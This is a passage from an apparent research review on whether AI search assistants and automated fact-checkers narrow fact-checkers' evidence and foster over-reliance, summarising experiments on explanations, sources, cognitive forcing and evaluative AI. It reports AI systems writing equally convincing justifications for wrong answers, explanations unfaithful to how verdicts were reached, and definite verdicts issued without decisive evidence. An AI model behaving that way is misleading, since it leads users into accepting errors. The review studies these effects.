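There is less evidence on retrieval, beyond Warren and colleagues' point about news articles and Wikipedia. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a way to measure one kind of concentration by putting the same questions to several services and calculating what share of each service's citations goes to its most-cited websites. A high share can be appropriate for a question about national waiting times, since the health ministry may deserve most of the citations. But for a question about the closed ward, national sources would crowd out the radio station.

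Users are unlikely to notice what a search tool has left out. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that secretly showed some people results for a balanced query about caffeine instead of the query they had typed. These people found the results as useful and relevant as other people found the results for their own queries. In a test with 793 people, the researchers also compared a chatbot instructed to give the most relevant answer with one instructed to cover several perspectives. The two chatbots led to different beliefs about ageing and mental ability, but people rated them as equally useful. Being satisfied with an assistant's sources therefore gives a fact-checker little reason to assume that the selection is broad.

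Newer assistants often work as search agents, programs in which a language model decides what to search for, what to open and when to stop. These agents can narrow a search before the user sees anything. According to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), they search longer and explore more when they cannot rely on what the model learned in training. When they can rely on that knowledge, they may search mainly to confirm it. For example, an agent whose model has learned that hospitals lack doctors might look for articles about the shortage and stop there.

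Agents also skip reading papers that their searches find. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) tested agents on 540 questions, each with one target paper. With keyword search, the target appeared in the results for 476 questions. In 277 cases, or 51% of all questions, the target was listed but the agent answered wrongly without opening it. Of those 277 attempts, 143 ended because the agent reached the limit on how much text it could handle, but 110 ended normally.

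More searching does not necessarily help. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines automated systems that can search again if their first results seem inadequate. For 19 claims, a single search missed part of the evidence even though Wikipedia contained everything needed. Follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three claims in any of the datasets. People may have the same difficulty. Leung and Urminsky asked half of 130 participants to search a second time about caffeine. The final beliefs of those participants were tied to their original beliefs at least as closely as were the beliefs of participants who searched once. A second search is useful only if it differs from the first in a way that matters, such as looking for information about the building instead of the staff.

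People who use summaries may make weaker connections between ideas, even when the summaries cover the topic well. Momeni and Hoeber (2026), in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, had 36 people research an unfamiliar topic in two sessions a week apart. One group could use and correct AI summaries of the material they had saved, while the other wrote their own notes. The summary group covered more concepts and got back to work faster in the second session, but the note-takers made richer connections between ideas. A fact-checker needs both breadth and connections. To check why the ward closed, for example, she has to know about the pipe and the doctors and notice that the pipe burst an hour before the closure.

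Accurate citations let a fact-checker recover what a summary leaves out, if she opens them. About two-thirds of participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) opened every document, compared with click rates near 7% in earlier research. Sharma and colleagues cite an independent audit that found early AI search systems, including Bing Chat, often gave answers with unsupported statements and inaccurate references. That audit is too old to show how accurate current chatbots are. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examines the quality of nine newer systems' references and how often users hover over or click on them.

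Even an up-to-date accuracy figure would not measure narrowing. Citation accuracy, like a claim matcher's precision, covers only what the tool has shown. Measuring narrowing requires recall, the share of relevant sources that the tool shows. If ten sources bear on the closure and an assistant accurately cites only the five that discuss staffing, its citation accuracy is 100%, but the fact-checker has not seen the other five.

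### Verdict first or questions first?

An assistant could open with a verdict, or first ask the user what she wants to know and which sources she would trust. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) came closest to comparing these two approaches in *Can You Tell Me?*. They gave 261 people a search engine and asked them to answer a medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain.

One group saw ordinary search results. Another saw the same kind of results below an AI overview that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. The last group saw the wrong overview too, but also had a chatbot that would not answer the question and instead asked users how they would search and judge sources.

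| | Ordinary results | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and questioning chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Searches per person | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Pages opened per person | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.69 |

The wrong overview clearly made people less accurate. It did not significantly change how many searches they made, but fewer of them opened a search result. This fits the idea that people accept a confident answer instead of reading further, although the comparison of who opened a result was unplanned.

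The last row of the table differs from the averages Bink and colleagues published, which were 2.00, 1.88 and 1.62 pages, with no significant difference between them. Those averages evidently leave out people who opened no pages, because only then do they match the 311 clicks the researchers recorded. With everyone included, people who had the questioning chatbot opened fewer than half as many pages as people with ordinary results.

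Lack of time probably explains this surprising outcome for a tool meant to encourage checking. Participants received £1 for a task expected to take seven minutes in total, and conversations with the chatbot lasted three minutes on average. Almost everyone in that group talked to the chatbot before searching. Many wanted it to answer the question, and one complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". A fact-checker with a day for the task might use the same advice to search more widely.

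The experiment cannot show whether asking people questions works better than giving them a verdict, because the group with the questioning chatbot also saw the overview's wrong verdict. That group was nine percentage points more accurate than the group that saw only the overview, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Because the overview was deliberately wrong, the results show how much harm a wrong answer does but not how often real overviews cause such harm.

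People also preferred results that gave positive answers about the treatment. Of the first results they clicked after each search, 56.0% had previews with only a positive answer and 1.8% had previews with only a negative one. Positive previews were about twice as common as negative ones, which explains only a small part of the gap. The correct answer to two of the three medical questions was no.

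A one-sided search may also sway people less if they first consider how the opposite search might affect them. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for caffeine's benefits or its risks. Before the search, they asked some participants how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. The question reduced the gap between the benefits and risks groups' later beliefs from 1.67 points to 0.87. Everyone still used the assigned term, so the question probably changed how people interpreted the results rather than what they looked for.

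The evidence for starting with sources is weaker. *Althea* (2026) describes an AI fact-checking system that offers several strategies. Participants who began by analysing a source or searching for experts went on to use more strategies than those who began with multi-step reasoning. But participants chose their own starting point, so those who were already thorough may have tended to start with the source. More than 70% of users started with source analysis, which was also the first option in the menu.

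### The order people choose for themselves

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people with university degrees decide for themselves when to use AI. Participants used the researchers' browser extension, FYI, to check an article about films against a dataset of 1,724 films. The extension has a chatbot, a table of the data, a tool for drawing charts and an automatic checker that gives a verdict.

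Nine participants usually consulted the AI first and then checked its answer by hand, mostly with a chart. Six usually began with the data and used AI as a supplement, although one of them never used it to verify a claim. Four used AI and the data in parallel, including one who is also counted among the nine. Another four fit none of these patterns, and many people changed their order from one claim to the next. One participant started with AI but turned to charts after the automatic checker gave a wrong verdict.

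Starting with AI did not stop participants from looking at the data. They opened the chart tool 55 times after running the automatic checker. But they had just practised with every tool, knew that the researchers were studying how they verified claims, and could open the evidence with one click. A fact-checker who needs evidence about the ward has to know whom to telephone.

The researchers had written six of the article's claims themselves and knew the right verdicts, which they could compare with 79 verdicts from both the participants and the automatic checker.

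| Correct verdict | Automatic checker right | Participants right |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Unverifiable | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The bottom row covers a single claim that the dataset could not settle, so its numbers are tiny. The result is still relevant to the closed ward, because the automated checker gave a definite verdict every time even though the material it could use lacked the decisive evidence. A fact-checker needs the tool to report when the available evidence is insufficient, so that she knows to look elsewhere. The tool used GPT-4.1, and newer models may be better at this.

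Nguyen-Truong and colleagues do not report whether people who began with AI were less accurate than those who began with the data. That comparison would not by itself show that the order affected accuracy, because participants chose their own order and those who were good with data tended to avoid AI. Everyone also worked from the same dataset, so the study could not measure how widely they would have searched.

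### When assistants widen the search

In the autumn of 2024, the Washington Post tested AI answers on 37,561 readers who searched its website. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. Some readers saw only ordinary search results, while others also saw an AI answer above the results that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

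Readers who got AI answers made 29% more searches and read 18% fewer articles per search, so they read about 6% more articles overall (1.29 × 0.82 = 1.06). They were no more likely to leave after a search, as about 21% of searches ended the session in both groups. This is good evidence against the idea that an AI answer always ends a search early. The trial was far larger than any of the laboratory experiments, and its readers were looking for things they wanted to know.

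Readers shown AI answers also came across a wider range of news. When Lee and colleagues counted both the answers displayed and the articles opened, each reader's consumption was spread over the equivalent of 5.55 topics, compared with 4.58 for readers without AI answers. This assumes that people read the answers on their screens. Counting only opened articles, the researchers found no significant difference in how widely individual readers spread their reading.

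Reading about more topics also doesn't mean seeing more evidence about any one claim. A reader who asks about the closed ward, then hospital funding, then an election has learned nothing more about the pipe. And the trial could not show whether AI answers led people to more independent sources, because every article came from one newspaper.

Caulfield (2026), who devised a widely taught method for checking online sources, makes a much bolder case for AI in *Manual fact-checking is over*. In November 2026, he described running a fact-checking agent he had built overnight, without supervision, on 82 photographs from the social network X. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on a shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition did not come out until June 2005. It also found a 2011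 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years.

For another picture, of the actor John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original photograph in an Australian newspaper. It was taken on a film set in 2023, and Cena was wearing different clothes. In both cases the agent searched more widely than most people would have. Few fact-checkers would think to look up when a game came out for a second console, and even fewer would have time to search this widely for 82 pictures in a night.

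Caulfield developed the tool he is reporting on. He read all 82 checks and called them brilliant, but he gives no error rate and chose which examples to show. He also says the results require human validation. An independent test would need people to check the same pictures without seeing the agent's answers, and to record evidence the agent missed.

His examples also suit an agent particularly well, because the decisive evidence was online. An agent that finds an obscure release date may still find nothing about the burst pipe. Assistants could therefore lead fact-checking desks to examine many more claims but rely more heavily on online evidence for each.

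### Fact-checkers have not had a comparable test

No study found so far tests whether search assistants and chatbots narrow the evidence that professional fact-checkers seek. Fact-checkers have habits that should protect them, such as going back to original documents and contacting the person who made a claim. For example, a one-sided question to a chatbot about a hospital does much less damage if the fact-checkers always call the hospital before publishing.

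However, Dudfield's review of Full Fact's past checks suggests that much of fact-checkers' work depends on evidence that no search can retrieve. For such claims, an assistant does the most harm if its answer makes phoning a source seem unnecessary. The experiments above cannot show how often that happens because they gave participants no one to phone.

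## Do explanations and visible evidence help people notice a wrong verdict?

Explanations make people more willing to accept a verdict, whether it is right or wrong. Seeing the evidence seems to help people notice a wrong verdict more than explanations do, but many still accept it even then. Almost all participants in these experiments were lay people. Schmitt's small group of journalists was the exception, and their accuracy did not depend on whether they saw explanations.

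### Why a fluent explanation can mislead

Suppose a tool labels the claim "Hospital waiting times have doubled since 2022" false and explains that the average wait rose from 50 minutes to 80. A fact-checker can look up the two numbers and see whether the verdict follows from them, which is why some fact-checkers say they want a reason as well as a score. But if the tool took the 2022 figure from the wrong table, the explanation would be just as convincing. To find the mistake, the fact-checker would have to open the right table, and a convincing explanation gives her less reason to do so.

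A language model can write a fluent explanation for either a right or a wrong answer to a question. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a paragraph of supporting details each time. When participants saw these explanations without sources, they rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 out of 7 on average, and the justification for wrong answers at 5.51.

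A convincing explanation should raise a reader's confidence in a verdict only if the tool's explanations for wrong verdicts tend to be less convincing. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and a reader finds 90% of the explanations for its right verdicts convincing. If she also finds 90% of the explanations for its wrong verdicts convincing, a convincing explanation should leave her 80% confident. If she finds only 30% of the explanations for wrong verdicts convincing, it should make her about 92% confident (0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06)).

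The explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (how closely it reflects what the model computed) from its plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) and its utility (whether it helps them do something). A model might label a claim false because it resembles other false claims, then write an explanation that cites ministry statistics. A fact-checker who verifies every step can still publish the argument if it is sound, but the mismatch matters more if she reads a few explanations to decide whether to trust the tool with the next claim.

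### Explanations, passages and arguments for both sides

In an early experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared explanations with the evidence itself (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*). They gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people.

One group of 16 people saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. The fourth group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw the passages and the same explanation as the third group. ChatGPT based all its explanations on the same ten passages, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

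Overall, people who saw a one-sided explanation judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for people who saw passages and 59% for people who saw only the claims. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, and reading the passages took two and a half. Explanations look like the better choice only when the results are not split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
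|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read the one-sided explanations accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Those who saw only the claims got 51% of the same claims wrong, so the explanations added about 14 percentage points to the error rate. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Asked for their reasons, they often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT.

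Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but people also lost much of the benefit of its correct verdicts. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in history for games won. ChatGPT argued for the claim by stating that he was third, and against it by stating, correctly, that he was fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which is right without a source. About 42% of the reasons people gave were about which side sounded stronger. In another 27%, both explanations supported the same answer, which was a useful clue that ChatGPT could not make a case for the other one.

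Whether one-sided explanations or passages lead to fewer errors depends on how often the model is right. Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. Explanations therefore do better overall when more than about 70% of the verdicts are right (8p > 19(1 − p), where p is the share of right verdicts). If readers responded to right and wrong verdicts as Si's participants did, and the model was right 95% of the time, those given explanations would judge 84% of claims correctly and those given passages 78%. Readers given explanations would still accept about two thirds of the wrong verdicts.

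This calculation probably makes one-sided explanations look better than they would be on a fact-checking desk. Si and colleagues made everyone choose "true" or "false", so participants who rejected a correct verdict gave a wrong answer. A fact-checker who doubts a correct verdict can keep looking, which takes time but doesn't cause an error, whereas one who accepts a wrong verdict may publish it.

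### Evidence on the screen

Adding the passages to a one-sided explanation did not clearly solve the problem. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. Those with both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they presumably read some of the evidence. If the difference is real, a wrong verdict misled people who had the means to reject it, which would fit the strong form of automation bias. But the difference could be chance, because each group made only about 70 judgements on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, and 11 points is about eight judgements.

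Evidence on the screen also can't help if the decisive part is missing. The ten passages included everything needed to settle 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right about 80% of these claims, but only 68% of the others, so it was more likely to be wrong when users had incomplete evidence to check it against.

Many tools give a list of links instead of passages. To test the effect of links, Kim and colleagues asked 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented AI system. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to real and generally accurate sources. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search elsewhere.

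| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People still accepted most of the wrong answers in every row, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Many participants would have given the wrong answer without Theta, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

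Participants opened at least one source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that came with sources, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but opened none, and 19.5% if they had no sources. The gap between the last two figures may be chance, or people may have learned something from the web addresses alone.

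Opening a source may not have caused all of the remaining improvement, because people who click are probably more careful anyway. Even among those who opened a source, 63% still gave the wrong answer. They may have missed the relevant passage, or found it and kept Theta's answer. Sources also made people more confident. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, their average confidence was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without them.

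### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to reach by putting two documents next to each verdict, each of which participants could open with one click. Three of the researchers had also carried out the interviews with ten fact-checkers. The 208 participants were crowdworkers. Each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with a verdict and a certainty score from an AI system. The system was right about four of the claims and wrong about four, and its certainty was above 50% for half of them.

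Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation. A verdict explanation gave reasons for the verdict. An uncertainty explanation described which parts of the evidence agreed or conflicted and how this affected the system's certainty. The third kind was a single sentence that only repeated the verdict and the score. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

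| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Across the groups, people used 73.4% of the right predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones, an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.50. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation in people's choices associated with one factor, after excluding what the other factors explain. Researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large. The system's certainty had an effect size of 0.21, with people using 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

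The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong predictions. The group with verdict explanations used 109 of the 276 wrong predictions it saw, and the group without explanations used 98. That difference of 11 is too small to establish that verdict explanations increase over-reliance, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

Participants who were given an explanation were much less likely to open every document, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Still, about two thirds of all participants opened every document (the figure given earlier from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes this experiment), and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues suggest that people read more than in earlier studies partly because the evidence was in the same window, the explanations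 referred to it directly, and participants may have thought fact-checking more important than answering trivia questions.

Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information, compared with 51.8% for the explanation and 31.0% for the certainty score. People who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence more (a correlation of −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But the researchers measured trust after the task, so reading the evidence may also have lowered people's trust by exposing mistakes.

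Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully, but their experiment can't establish this because it had no comparison group without the evidence. Participants used 35.7% of the wrong predictions, which isn't comparable with the 68% to 83% of wrong answers accepted in Kim's experiment, because unsure participants in Warren's experiment could ask for more research, while those in Kim's still had to give an answer.

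The option to do more research is closer to a fact-checker's real choice, but participants in the experiment gave up nothing by choosing it. They chose it for 64% of the wrong predictions and 27% of the right ones. If a desk behaved the same way with a tool that gave the right verdict on 900 of 1,000 claims, it would do more research on about 303 claims. The tool's verdict would have been right for 239 of those and wrong for 64. The desk would use the other 36 wrong verdicts. Choosing more research also doesn't mean that someone noticed an error. Warren and colleagues asked participants whether they thought the AI was wrong or whether they just needed more information, but the results section does not report the two answers separately.

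The certainty scores are hard to interpret too. The system correctly rated one claim about windmills false "with 31% certainty", which sounds like a reason to believe the claim. High certainty did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong predictions at each level. People still used more of the high-certainty predictions. The score may have influenced them, or the four claims with high scores may have seemed easier, but eight claims are too few to tell.

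### The clues people noticed

People who rejected wrong verdicts often did so because the explanation contradicted itself. Si's participants who had only a one-sided explanation gave this reason in about 41% of such cases. For example, ChatGPT labelled as false a true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but its explanation gave those same places. Participants who also had the passages mostly relied on them (64%), and only 16% of their reasons mentioned a contradiction.

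Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers also contained contradictions. The answer about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, making Brazil's share roughly half, not two thirds. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. So contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, although most people still missed or ignored them. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, some other feature of those questions may also have contributed to the difference.

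These clues may be less useful with current models. Si's explanations came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Kim's from a 2024 version. Warren's system used a 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on the researchers' own computers. Newer and larger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are probably less likely to come with an obvious contradiction, so readers who have learned to look for contradictions would catch a smaller share of them.

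Checking the explanation against a document can expose a wrong verdict even when the model makes no obvious mistakes. Some of Warren's participants described doing this, and one said the AI seemed less trustworthy when its verdict contradicted the evidence. But they had only two short documents per claim, and it would be much harder to notice that a tool had quoted one sentence out of context from a 200-page report.

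### Why high ratings are not enough

Some studies measure how people rate explanations rather than whether they notice errors. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, used an online platform to recruit 103 journalists, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience. The journalists rated the work of a system that breaks a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, searches the web for answers, and writes a verdict with an explanation.

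In about 86% of evaluations, the journalists considered the system's support for its verdict adequate or better. In 60%, they found its summary more credible and rigorous than one written by human fact-checkers. But in about a third of evaluations, they did not find that the two summaries agreed on the facts. When the summaries disagree, at least one may be wrong, and the study did not test whether the journalists could tell which.

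Altoe and colleagues also used these ratings to check for hallucinations. Ratings are unsuitable for this, because a journalist who has not looked up a claim cannot tell whether the system invented it. When Kim's participants had an explanation without sources, they gave right and wrong answers almost the same marks for justification. The journalists' ratings don't show that they would have done better.

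The system was wrong often enough for this to matter. On a mixed set of claims from several fact-checking organisations, excluding claims about images and claims that nobody could verify, it chose the correct label or a neighbouring one, such as "mostly true" instead of "true", about 70% of the time. Its verdicts on the other 30% or so were at least two steps away from the human ones. A good test would have included some of these verdicts without telling the journalists which they were.

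The ratings are still evidence of what journalists want. Several participants raised concerns about how the system chose its sources and handled their bias, as fact-checkers have in interviews. Journalists may reject a tool they find opaque, even if it is accurate. Developers therefore have good reason to ask about transparency, but they need a separate test to find out whether journalists can catch the tool's errors.

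An experiment that measures behaviour can still miss over-reliance if the tool is never wrong. Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, showed 180 people political news with a "true" or "false" label from an automated fact-checker. Some also saw explanations, such as charts of which words had influenced the label, or excerpts from related articles. The explanations had limited effects on whether people agreed with the labels but made their judgements more alike, which Lim and Perrault interpret as a sign that people relied on the explanations. They measured agreement with the labels by comparing people's answers with the truth, which works only if every label was right. Relying on the explanations was therefore harmless in this experiment, and the results cannot show how people would have responded to a wrong label.

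### Which findings should carry over to fact-checkers

Findings about the software, for example that a model can write a good paragraph in support of a wrong verdict, should apply to anyone who uses it. If the tool fails to retrieve the decisive document, neither a crowdworker nor a fact-checker will see it on the screen, but a fact-checker may know that a document is missing and where to get it.

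Explanations also seem likely to reduce how much professionals read, as they did for Warren's participants. Saving reading time is one of the main reasons to use such a tool, and a fact-checker on deadline has more reason to save time than a crowdworker does. Some fact-checkers have rules that should counteract this. The American trainer, for example, said she would click through to every source. The experiments cannot show how well fact-checkers keep to such rules when they are busy.

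The rates of over-reliance are much less likely to carry over to fact-checkers. Kim's participants were paid $3.75 for a session that typically took 15 minutes, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers. Neither they nor Warren's participants were supposed to look for evidence elsewhere, though doing so is most of a fact-checker's job. In Schmitt's experiment, the journalists followed wrong ratings less than the crowdworkers did. Fact-checkers would probably also be better at spotting that 213 million is not two thirds of 430 million, since they routinely check politicians' arithmetic.

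The wording of the task also matters. When Warren and colleagues piloted their experiment, they first asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. The first three participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a time limit and asked whether to use the AI's prediction, so that people would pay attention to it. Fact-checkers normally start by asking whether a claim is true, so they may rely on the AI less than participants in the final experiment did, unless their desk gives them a queue of AI verdicts to approve, which would be much closer to the final experiment's task.

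Professionals may also do worse than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. Si's participants often trusted ChatGPT because they did not know the subject, and fact-checkers regularly check claims about subjects that are new to them. Also, half of the AI's verdicts were wrong in Kim's and Warren's experiments, so participants had many chances to see something suspicious. If a newsroom's tool is wrong about one claim in 20, a fact-checker may see a long run of correct suggestions before a wrong one, as Dratsch's radiologists did.

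The largest uncertainty comes from the missing source names. Warren and colleagues hid them so that participants' opinions of particular publications would not affect the results, and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some tried to guess the sources anyway, and a few took statistics as a sign of quality. Fact-checkers working this way could not have used one of their most important skills, judging who produced a document and why.

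Source names could help a fact-checker reject a wrong verdict that rests on a lobby group's press release, but they could also make her less careful. Several of Kim's participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and most people never opened one. Likewise, a fact-checker who sees the health ministry cited beside a waiting-time figure may accept the figure without opening the ministry's table, even though the tool could have copied the number from the wrong row.

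## Which working rules and tool designs reduce over-reliance?

Designs that make people think before they see a tool's answer reduce over-reliance, but they still accept many wrong suggestions. Other designs have had mixed results, and most newsroom rules are based on professional judgement. None of the experiments below measured over-reliance among professional fact-checkers.

### Thinking before the answer appears

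Cognitive forcing means interrupting people as they make a decision, so that they have to think instead of following a habit. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI suggestions. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

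The researchers tried three forms of cognitive forcing. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
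| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people without AI still did far better than people with it, whether or not forcing was used. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

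Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good advice. If the averages combine in the simplest way, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, though this five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be chance. On these figures, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the tool was wrong more than about 21% of the time (19w > 5(1 − w), where w is the share of wrong suggestions).

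Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). In general, those who liked or trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong, so a manager who picks the tool staff prefer may choose badly. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, their share of completely correct answers rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's share rose from 3% to 6%, which may be due to chance. Fact-checkers may well enjoy such work more than the average online worker, but nobody has tested whether forcing helps them more.

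*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes Buçinca's earlier experiment as evidence for making users consider why a suggestion might be wrong. None of the three designs in that experiment required this. A newsroom rule to write down one reason to doubt each suggestion may be sensible, but the experiment is not evidence for it.

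Having fact-checkers answer before they see the tool's answer is an attractive rule because they have to look for evidence before the tool can discourage them from looking. But a complete first answer takes as long as working without the tool.

A quicker version would be for the fact-checker to write down, before opening the assistant, what evidence would settle the claim and who has it. For the claim about the emergency ward closing on 3 May, she might write "duty manager, staff rota". She would then notice if the assistant's answer contained neither. Writing down a guess at the verdict would be riskier, because she might start defending it. None of these experiments tested either shortcut.

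### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

A tool could also give no verdict. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses a hypothesis and the software provides evidence for and against it. The software may also rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. A fact-checker could ask for evidence that the ward closed because of a staff shortage, then for evidence that it closed because of damage to the building.

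*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a version that uses "weight of evidence", which measures how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the fact's probability if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, a union complaint about understaffing might be twice as likely if a shortage closed the ward as if something else did, so its weight in base 2 is log₂(2) = +1. A rota showing a full team that night might be only a quarter as likely if a shortage closed the ward, so its weight is log₂(1/4) = −2. The weights add up to −1, which means the two facts together are half as likely if a shortage closed the ward as if something else did.

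Adding the weights works only if the facts are independent. Five articles that copy one press release should not count five times. The total also leaves out anything the software did not find, such as the duty manager's logbook.

In two experiments, people using this approach made more accurate decisions and over-relied less than people who received a recommendation with an explanation, but they under-relied slightly more. They also focused more on the evidence than on their own background knowledge. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), they did not take longer to decide. By contrast, Si and colleagues' participants lost much of the benefit of correct verdicts when they saw arguments for both sides.

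One experiment found that people judged misinformation less accurately when a chatbot withheld its verdict. In *Keep talking and nobody decides* (2025), Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues asked 99 people, mostly young adults, to judge social media posts with the help of two chatbots that differed in their level of automation, meaning how much of the decision the software takes over. One first said that the post did or did not contain misinformation, using words such as "probably" or "definitely". The other said only that there were many opinions about the post and asked how it could help.

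Participants judged 82% of posts correctly when the chatbot gave a recommendation and 76% when it didn't. They sent slightly more messages to the chatbot that gave no recommendation (1.29 per post, against 1.14) and trusted the two chatbots about equally. Each person judged five posts with each chatbot, so the six-point difference is about 30 of the 495 judgements made with each.

A newsroom can learn little about over-reliance from this result, because Mortaga and colleagues did not separate right recommendations from wrong ones. If nearly all of them were right, following them without thinking would have worked well. The comparison also put the evaluative approach at a disadvantage. The second chatbot offered no evidence until someone asked for it, and some participants never sent a message, so they got a verdict from the first chatbot but nothing useful from the second. A fairer test would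 show the evidence from the start.

### Checking a claim in steps

Fact-checkers often break a claim into parts, and software can do the same. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 233 crowdworkers and ten claims. An AI system split each claim into three statements, found Wikipedia passages for each, and combined its three judgements into a verdict. For example, it split a claim about a trade agreement into whether the agreement was a treaty, whether it extended trade rules to services, and whether all World Trade Organization members had joined it. The system was right about seven of the ten claims.

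All participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's verdict, and could then change it. Some judged the whole claim at once, and others judged each of the three statements first. The last two columns below are averages calculated from the results for individual claims.

| What participants did | Accuracy, all ten claims | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
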